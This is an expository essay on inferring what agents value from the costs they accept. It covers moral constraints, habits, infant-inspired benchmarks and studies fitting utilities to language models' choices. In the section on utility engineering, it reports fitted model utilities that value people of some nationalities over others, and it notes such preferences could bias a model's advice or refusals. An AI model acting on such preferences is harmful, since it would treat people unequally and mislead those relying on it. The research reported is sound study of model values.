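Economists have often modelled norms as rewards and costs. *What makes us act together?* similarly lists moral considerations, along with energy levels and delay, among the influences on everyday comparisons of cost and reward. Cserne (2019), in *The Uneasy Case for Parsimony in (Law and) Economics*, accepts that economists can model morality by attaching utility to following a norm, but objects that this confuses tastes with judgments. A person needs no reason to prefer one flavour of ice cream, but if she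 supports the death penalty because she thinks it deters murder, evidence that it doesn't should change her mind. A model that treats her view as a fixed cost would leave out its dependence on evidence.

The alternative is to treat a moral rule as a constraint, which removes an option before the person compares rewards and costs. The two ideas predict different behaviour. Suppose somebody offers a woman money to tell a lie, refusing has a utility of 0, and her choice noise is κ = 1. The table gives the probability that she lies:

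| Value of the offer | Lying costs 10 | Lying costs 100 | Lying is not an option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.7% | about 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 50% | about 0 | 0 |
| 15 | 99.3% | about 0 | 0 |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 50% | 0 |
| 200 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 0 |

A large enough offer would get someone to lie if lying had a finite cost for her, but not if she had a constraint against it. An observer who has only seen her refuse offers of up to 15 can't tell a cost of 100 from a constraint. Larger offers would help, but if she keeps refusing, he can always suppose that the cost is higher still. The constraint hypothesis is riskier, since a single lie for money would refute it.

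If a modeller writes a constraint as an infinite cost, even a one-in-a-million chance of breaking the rule has an infinite expected cost. A driver who treated killing a pedestrian this way would never start her car. The modeller could instead use a lexicographic preference, which works like alphabetical order. The woman would compare her options by honesty first and look at the money only to break a tie. Cserne notes that standard utility functions can't represent such preferences.

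A single yes-or-no rule, such as never lying for money, can be written as a reward if the value of money has an upper limit, but this fails when there is risk. Suppose a woman values honesty at 1 and m units of money at m/(1 + m), which never reaches 1. No amount of money would then persuade her to lie. But she would accept a 10% risk of having to lie if it raised her pay from 1 to 9, because 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 is more than 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. If she actually refuses that risk for any amount of money, the modeller needs a separate rule for which risks she accepts.

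Costs and constraints also differ when one wrong could prevent others. Somebody who puts the same cost on every lie, whoever tells it, should tell one lie to stop five other people from lying. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in 1974 that moral rights limit what a person may do, rather than giving her a total number of violations to minimise. A modeller could count only a person's own lies, but then that person should still lie once today to avoid lying five times next week.

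The distinction also affects what an observer can infer. If a woman walks past a banana one step away, and a step costs 0.5, the banana seems to be worth less than 0.5 to her. If the banana belongs to a stranger and stealing costs her another 10, the observer can infer only that it is worth less than 10.5 to her. If stealing isn't an option for her, the observer learns nothing about how much she likes bananas.

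Calling a rule a cost may change how people treat it. Cserne quotes a 1982 article by Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, who argued that managers should break economic regulations when it is profitable to do so. Such a manager would treat a $1 million fine as the price of an action that earns $2 million. Cserne worries that people who learn to see rules as costs will start to act accordingly, and cites evidence that economics students are less willing to cooperate than other students. That evidence is hard to interpret, because less cooperative people may be more likely to choose economics.

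### Habits

People who act from habit may not be comparing rewards and costs. In an experiment by the psychologist Christopher Adams, rats learned to press a lever for food, and Adams then made the food unattractive by pairing it with illness. Moderately trained rats stopped pressing the lever, but extensively trained rats kept pressing it. An observer who assumed the rats were maximising utility would conclude that the extensively trained ones still wanted the food.

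In *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (2016), Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues tested whether people allow for habits when they predict what others will do. In one experiment, 264 adults saw a map on which an agent took the shortest route from work to home either twice or eight times. A shortcut then opened. Among those who had seen two trips, 94% predicted that the agent would take it, compared with 86% of those who had seen eight. When the agent kept to the old route, 43% of the two-trip group and 57% of the eight-trip group explained this with words such as "routine" or "autopilot".

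People therefore have some idea of habit but may give it too little weight when predicting what someone will do. Gershman and colleagues cite a study of virtual mazes in which, after nine repetitions, most participants overlooked half of the shortcuts that became available. In another of their experiments, 51 people read about a commuter called Bob and judged how likely he was to take a new shortcut after between 5 and 100 days on his usual route. They thought a habit was more likely the longer he had been commuting, but their average estimate levelled off at around 50%. The instructions mentioned habits, so this experiment doesn't show that people would think of them unprompted.

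There are at least two ways to fit Bob's habit into the formula. One gives him a reward for taking the familiar route. The other gives him a cost of thinking. If working out a new route costs 3 and he expects it to save him 2, he does better to keep the old one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour this second kind of explanation, which treats many apparent errors as sensible ways of saving mental effort. The two explanations predict different behaviour if a colleague tells Bob about the shortcut. If he likes the old route, he should stay on it, but if he was only saving himself the thinking, he should switch. If he agrees that the shortcut is better and still takes the old route the next morning, neither explanation works very well.

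People can also plan around their habits. In *Model based planners reflect on their model-free propensities*, participants who tended to pick new options arranged their surroundings so that new options would pay off. To predict such a person, an observer needs to know her habits as well as her rewards. Jara-Ettinger thinks people do learn such things about one another, for instance that a friend is forgetful or impatient, and that these differences are missing from models in which everyone chooses the same way.

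### Does everything fit on one scale?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object more generally that a single number per outcome can't represent everything people value. They describe someone choosing between staying in a democratic country, where she is at severe risk of poverty, and moving to one that offers material security but no political freedom. She may think neither option is better without thinking they are equally good.

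The difference shows up if the country without political freedom offers her a little more money. If the options had been equal, she should now prefer to move. If she still can't say which is better, they weren't equal, and no pair of numbers describes her attitude. This is also a problem for how the formula measures cost. A cost of 3 is a sacrifice she would be indifferent about making in exchange for something worth 3, and for some values she may not be able to name such a sacrifice.

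An observer could hardly detect this from her choices alone. Under the softmax rule with κ = 1, an agent that finds two options equal picks each half the time, and raising one option's utility by 0.1 raises the probability of choosing it only to 52%. Detecting that change would take thousands of choices, far more than anyone makes about emigrating. Asking her would be more useful. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, experiments have found that people do have incomplete preferences of this kind.

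Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a model with three stages. A person first evaluates the options separately by each of her values, such as freedom and security. She then tries to weigh these values against one another, which may leave some options unranked, and then decides. In this model, U = R − C describes the cases in which the weighing succeeds. The separate values could also help an observer predict her choices among new options, because they include her reasons and not just a ranking. But an observer who sees only her actions would have even more to infer, and they doubt that decisions alone contain enough information.

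The best defence of the formula is that most actions it has to explain are much simpler than emigrating. Someone who crosses a room for a banana usually hasn't made any promises and faces no conflict between deep values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves say that reward functions are useful because they are compact, and that any replacement should be compact too. Cserne cites the philosopher Jon Elster, who held that social scientists should try rational-choice explanations first, without assuming that they will always succeed.

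On this view, a modeller can add concern for others, a taste for company or a moral constraint when the simple formula fails, as long as the addition also predicts choices that she didn't use to estimate it. An experimenter could test Curioni and colleagues' reward for acting together this way, by measuring how many points people give up for a partner in one game, then using that number to predict how difficult coordination must become in another game before the same people choose to work alone. Curioni and colleagues leave open whether any level of difficulty would lead people to make that choice.

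## Can AI systems infer values from costs, and can their own values be inferred this way?

An AI system can make these inferences or be the subject of them. A household robot may have to infer what people want from the trouble they take to get it, which requires a good model of how people choose. A researcher may try to infer what a language model values from the options it picks, but this requires some evidence that the language model weighs rewards against costs at all.

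### Infant experiments for machines

*AGENT* (Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, 2021) turned several infant experiments into a benchmark for comparing computer models. One of its four scenarios closely follows the 2017 experiments with barriers, ramps and gaps. The program is first shown four animations, in which an agent is willing to get past a medium obstacle to reach one object but only an easy obstacle to reach a second. In a fifth animation, both objects are present and the agent goes to one of them. The program rates how surprising this choice is, and should give a higher rating when the agent goes to the second object.

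In some trials, the two objects are equally easy to reach in the fifth animation. In others, the less preferred object is harder to reach. This second kind of trial is a weaker test, because a program that ignored rewards and always expected the easier option would get it right. The benchmark never puts the harder obstacle in front of the preferred object, which is the only case where reward and cost favour different choices.

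Leaving that case out makes sense. If the obstacles cost as much as the infants' barriers did in the earlier example, the preferred object's reward is between 3.5 and 5, and the other's is between 2 and 3.5. With an easy obstacle, at a cost of 2, in front of the preferred object and nothing in front of the other, the preferred object's utility would be between 1.5 and 3, and the other's between 2 and 3.5. These ranges overlap, so even a perfect observer couldn't tell which object the agent should choose. The scenario therefore tests whether a program can rank two rewards, not measure them.

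Shu and colleagues tested two programs. BIPaCK uses inverse planning and has built-in knowledge of objects and physics. ToMnet-G is a neural network that learns from examples to predict what agents will do. ToMnet-G did fairly well when the test scenes were like those it had trained on, but it had trouble with new physical layouts and scenarios. BIPaCK did better on both. Shu and colleagues conclude that a program needs some representation of how agents plan, whether learned or built in, to match people on these tests. BIPaCK had an advantage, though, because its programmers gave it the concepts that the benchmark was designed to test.

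In the same year, Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues published the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, which uses simpler scenes, with agents moving around mazes. In 2023, Gala Stojnić and colleagues used it to compare 11-month-old infants with neural networks. The infants expected agents to go for particular objects rather than particular places, and to take efficient routes. The networks failed to match them, although in 2022 Tan Zhi-Xuan and others had reported near-perfect accuracy on most of the benchmark's tasks with a Bayesian model of planning. The benchmark doesn't include trade-offs between cost and reward, so the comparison doesn't test whether infants are better than machines at inferring value from cost.

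### Language models as observers

Researchers built those programs for a single kind of test, whereas language models can attempt almost any question about what somebody wants. Early language models were poor at inferring value from cost, though. *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models* (2023) describes a test that used pictures from Jara-Ettinger and colleagues' research. The pictures show an astronaut who crosses different terrains and may pick up packages, and the models judged how costly each terrain was and how rewarding each package was. Their answers accounted for at most 4% of the variation in people's judgments about cost and 11% for reward. Claude 3 did best on reward, with a regression coefficient of 0.39. The models also had some trouble naming the background colour of the pictures, so they may have failed partly because they couldn't see the scene properly.

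These models are long out of date. There seem to be few if any published tests of 2026 models on this task or on the AGENT scenario, so we don't know how well current models would do.

Other researchers have given the two halves of the inference to different programs. Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, present a method called LAIP. It works as follows:

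1. A language model lists hypotheses about what the agent prefers and gives each a prior probability.
2. At each step, the language model considers what the agent can see and what it can do next.
3. For each hypothesis, it estimates how likely the agent would be to take each action.
4. When the agent acts, the program updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule.

The language model only has to predict what a person with certain preferences would do, which may be easier than inferring preferences from an action. An ordinary calculation then uses these predictions to infer the preferences behind an action.

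Gelpí and colleagues tested LAIP on a variant of the food truck problem. An agent starts in a room from which it can see that a Chinese restaurant is open. A Mexican restaurant is also open. The agent walks through a second room to a third, where it can see whether a Japanese restaurant is open, then turns back and eats at the Chinese one. If the Japanese restaurant is closed, the agent probably likes Japanese food best, then Chinese, then Mexican. If it is open, the walk makes little sense, and the agent probably has weak or inconsistent preferences.

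All the methods used GPT-4o and the same 20 hypotheses, each with a prior of 5%. One hypothesis was the ranking that best fits the walk when the Japanese restaurant is closed. Three others, with a combined prior of 15%, described weak or changeable preferences. The table shows the probabilities after the whole walk:

| Method | Japanese closed: the ranking that fits best | Japanese open: weak or changeable preferences |
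|---|---|---|
| LAIP | 48.4% | 41.8% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 11.9% | 28.6% |
| ReAct | 3.7% | 21.7% |
| Reflexion | 0.3% | 10.4% |
| Direct answer | 1.2% | 12.6% |

ReAct and Reflexion are general methods for making a language model reason in several rounds. Both increased the probability that the agent preferred Chinese food, apparently because the agent ended up eating some. When the Japanese restaurant was closed, three of the five methods gave the best hypothesis a lower probability after the walk than before it. LAIP's estimates changed most when the agent turned back from the third room, the most informative moment.

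Gelpí and colleagues also report that LAIP comes close to an ideal Bayesian observer and helps smaller language models that usually do badly on such problems. This is good evidence that inverse planning can improve a language model's inferences, but not that language models use anything like the naive utility calculus themselves, because the researchers supplied the inverse planning.

A language model can also supply the alternative actions and ratings that psychologists usually have to write in by hand. *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (2026) gives the example of Alice and Bob sharing one burrito at a food truck. What we conclude about them depends on what else we think they could have done. In the paper's model, one language model component lists the alternatives, and another rates each for desire, risk and physical effort. An inverse planner could then use these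 ratings in place of costs set by an experimenter. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models for Grounded Theory-of-Mind Reasoning On-The-Fly* (2025) similarly uses language models to help build the whole model of the agent.

### Fitting utilities to a language model's choices

When the language model is the one being observed, researchers usually start by asking it to choose. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues gave language models many pairs of outcomes and asked which they preferred. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, using a model of choice that goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x), and its utility on a particular occasion varies around that average with a standard deviation σ(x). The probability of choosing x over y is

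P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ(x)² + σ(y)²] )

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability, using the normal distribution. If both standard deviations are 1, an outcome with an average utility 1 higher than another's wins 76% of the time, and one that is 3 higher wins 98% of the time. This works much like the softmax rule with a different kind of noise. A computer searches for the averages and standard deviations that best fit all the choices.

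Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' choices fitted this pattern better. Some of the fitted utilities were troubling because they implied that a model valued the lives of people from some countries more than those of people from others. A model that acted on such values could do harm its developers never intended.

These utilities have no separate term for cost. Picking the first outcome takes a language model no more work than picking the second, so any cost cancels out, and the fitted number is a reward with an arbitrary zero and scale. Researchers often set the average utility of all the outcomes to zero. On that scale, saving a cockroach had a utility of −2.49 for the model Qwen3.6 Plus. This means that the cockroach ranked far below the average animal on the list, not that the model would rather let it die. The researchers also never saw the model give anything up for an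 outcome, whereas the circle jumped a barrier for the triangle.

### Do models work harder for outcomes they prefer?

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether these utilities affect how well a model works. They used seven models: DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.5, MiMo V2.5 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and Qwen3.6 Plus. Each model chose between outcomes of four kinds: saving people of different religions, saving people of different nationalities, saving animals of different species, and enacting government policies. Zhou and Ackerman fitted utilities separately for each model and each kind of outcome, leaving out 5% of the pairs. The models chose consistently. The utilities correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices between the omitted pairs on average, and never less than 88.9%. They also rose almost perfectly with the number of people or animals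 saved.

The models then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts, and technical incident reports, and translated text from Chinese to English. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's work was judged the best. Each comparison used two pieces by the same model on the same task, one done for an outcome in the top third of that model's own ranking and the other for an outcome in the bottom third. Three other language models judged which piece was better without being told about the outcomes.

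If the fitted utilities work as rewards, a better prize should lead to better work. As in the expected value of control theory, an agent that subtracts cost from reward should choose the effort e that maximises

P(e) × R − C(e)

where R is the reward of the prize, P(e) is the chance of winning it and C(e) is the cost of the effort. As long as effort is costly and improves the odds, a larger prize should never lead to less effort and will usually lead to more.

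Zhou and Ackerman found no such effect. The first row of the table shows how often the judges preferred the work done for the better prize. The other rows show comparisons that tested whether anything in the prompt could change the quality of the work. Ties don't count, so 50% means no difference:

| Comparison | Essays | Grant abstracts | Incident reports | Translations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
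| Preferred prize beats less preferred prize | 50.2% | 53.8% | 52.7% | 47.9% | 51.2% |
| Urged to work hard beats not urged | 84.0% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 61.8% | 76.8% |
| Told it is "world-class" beats told it is "skilled" | 74.4% | 60.8% | 55.1% | 54.4% | 61.2% |
| Harmful prize beats no prize | 40.8% | 29.9% | 46.9% | 44.4% | 40.5% |

The 95% interval for the average effect of the preferred prize runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, which allows for a small effect but not a large one. The preferred prize did not reliably improve results in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, whereas urging the models to work hard did so in 25 of them. The judges also declared a tie in more than half of the 8,400 comparisons between prizes, and counting each tie as half a win would bring the result even closer to 50%.

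Zhou and Ackerman looked for several other explanations. The models did not reliably do better work for the preferred prize even when the gap in utility was larger, which suggests that the prizes were not just too similar. Giving the models a chance to think about the prizes, by letting them reason before writing essays, made no difference. The models also don't seem to have been doing their best already for the less preferred prizes. Their work for a preferred prize was no better than their ordinary work, winning 48.6% of the time against it, and they easily improved on their ordinary work when urged. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 people didn't make their work better than when there was no prize.

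An agent that multiplies reward by a factor that depends on effort, instead of subtracting a cost, would also work equally hard for a small prize and a large one, but it would have no reason to work that hard when there is no prize.

### Does effort cost a model anything?

Perhaps the models don't experience effort as a cost. A person who writes a better essay gives up time and gets tired, while a language model just produces more or different text. If C(e) is zero, the formula predicts maximum effort for any prize worth having, so a better prize can't increase effort.

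However, a model with no cost of effort should already have been writing as well as it could, so urging should not have helped. Since it did, either effort has some kind of cost for the models, or they don't set their effort by weighing rewards against costs. The second seems more likely, because language models learn to follow instructions, and a plea to work hard is close to an instruction. The plea may indicate what sort of text to write without making success any more valuable to the model. Urging made the essays 17 words longer on average, while a better prize added 0.3 words. The urged essays also used rarer words, and the judges tended to prefer longer essays.

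Evidence from other tasks also suggests that models don't economise on effort. Many current models let users choose how much the model reasons before it answers. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) compares these settings on tasks that the models can solve at every level. The models used far more tokens (the pieces of text they produce) at higher settings, even though the extra work added nothing. An agent that wanted to save effort would have done about the same amount of work at every setting. Users pay for those tokens, but the models do not appear to take that cost into account. Turning reasoning off didn't remove the cost, because the models then took more steps to finish.

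A single piece of writing may also be a poor measure of motivation. The prompts told the models not to mention the sponsor and, in three of the four tasks, to focus only on the subject of the writing, which a model could reasonably take as a reason to ignore the prize. A model may also have doubted that the sponsor existed. But harmful prizes lowered the quality of the work in the same kind of prompt, so the models didn't ignore everything the prompts said about consequences. Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful outcomes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid helping with, which may explain why these outcomes had an effect and the models' own rankings did not.

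Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the fitted utilities aren't desires of the kind that motivate people and animals, and that alarming ones are therefore not necessarily a danger. This is a reasonable conclusion about how hard models will work for an outcome, but a preference can do harm in other ways. They cite Katarina Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences predicted which charities the models recommended and what they refused to do, although effects on task performance were mixed or absent. A model that favours people of one nationality could give biased advice without working any harder for them. Zhou and Ackerman also left out the most advanced models because of the expense.

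### Points and pain

Some experiments ask a model to give something up. In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024), Keeling and colleagues had language models play a game for points. In some versions, the option with the most points came with a stated amount of pain, and in others an option with fewer points came with pleasure. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026), which studies how a model reaches such decisions internally, gives a typical wording in which the model picks 1, 2 or 3 and gets that many points, but picking 3 also brings a momentary pain with a stated strength from 1 to 10.

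An observer can treat this choice like the walk for a banana. Picking 3 has a utility of 3 minus the cost of the pain, and picking 2 has a utility of 2. If a model picks 3 when the pain is 5 but picks 2 when it is 6, then a pain of 5 costs it less than one point and a pain of 6 costs it more. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Command R+, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each switched like this in at least one version of the game, once the pain or pleasure was strong enough.

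Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided the pain however mild it was. Even the weakest pain may have outweighed a point, or the models may have followed a rule against choosing pain at all. Offering them 1,000 points for picking 3 would help distinguish these explanations, just as a larger bribe would help show whether someone refuses to lie on principle or because the first bribe was too small.

Developers have since replaced these models, but the larger problem is that nobody inflicted any pain. A model that has read what people write about pain could make the same choices even if nothing were at stake for it. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) raises this concern and also suggests that a model might just compare the strength of the words. The paper therefore replaces pain and pleasure with other threats and rewards. This can show whether the trade-offs depend on particular words, but the new threats are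 still only statements in a prompt.

### Do the inferred values carry over to other tasks?

A reward should carry over to new situations, as the banana's does when somebody moves it. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, tested this with Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. The models took 15 short tests of their preferences and also played three games with a scripted partner. In each round of a game, a model had 10 tokens (units of play money here, not pieces of text) and decided how many to contribute or use. Apart from a scaling factor, Abels and colleagues describe its utility as

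U = m × [(1 − a) × X + a × Y] − q × |X − Y| + v × E

X is the model's own total payoff, Y is its partner's, and E is the effect on an imaginary environment. The weights m, q and v measure how much payoffs, inequality and the environment count in the model's choices, and a is the share of the payoff weight given to the partner's payoff.

In one game, a player who contributes a token gets back less than a token, but the partner also gets something. Suppose the giver gets back 0.6 and the partner gets 0.8, so contributing costs the giver 0.4. If we ignore inequality and the environment, and a is the weight a model puts on its partner's payoff, the model should contribute when 0.8a is greater than 0.4(1 − a), that is, when a is above one third. If the model keeps its tokens, we can infer that a is below one third, provided that the model understands the game and plans well.

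Abels and colleagues estimate the weights together with five features of how the model chooses, including how noisy its choices are, how far ahead it plans and whether it tends to repeat itself. This predicted new choices better than assuming that the model planned perfectly.

Without instructions about what to value, all three models seemed generous in the short tests, where a was close to one half, but in the games a was close to zero. The models also seemed to care less about the environment in the games. Poor planning over several rounds can't fully explain the difference, because the models still earned more for themselves in the last round than expected from the short tests.

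Abels and colleagues had more success using values inferred from one game to predict choices in another. They gave the models written descriptions of what to care about, estimated the models' value weights and habits of choice in one game, and applied these estimates unchanged to another. The estimates usually predicted choices at least as accurately as assuming that the models followed their instructions perfectly. But the inferred values weren't fully stable. When told to care only about the environment, the models had an average environmental weight of 0.985 in a game about avoiding a shared loss and 0.423 in a game about using up a shared resource. The models may have followed the instruction less closely in the second game, or misjudged which choices would protect the resource. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that different combinations of preferences and imperfect choice might explain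 the same behavior. They also used only one wording for each game and description, so other wordings might give different results.

Researchers can watch a language model's choices and also look inside it, which they can't do nearly as well with people. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes each state by the activity it produces in the model's network, and uses a simple form of inverse reinforcement learning to infer how much the model values that state. The method assumes that the model compares only the states its next action could lead to, and chooses among them by the softmax rule. The inferred value of a state may therefore include the value of what the model can reach from there. If a researcher used this method on the woman on the grid, the square next to the banana would seem almost as valuable as the banana, although she gets nothing from standing there.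 If somebody then moved the banana, the researcher would predict the wrong route, because the square would still have its old inferred value.
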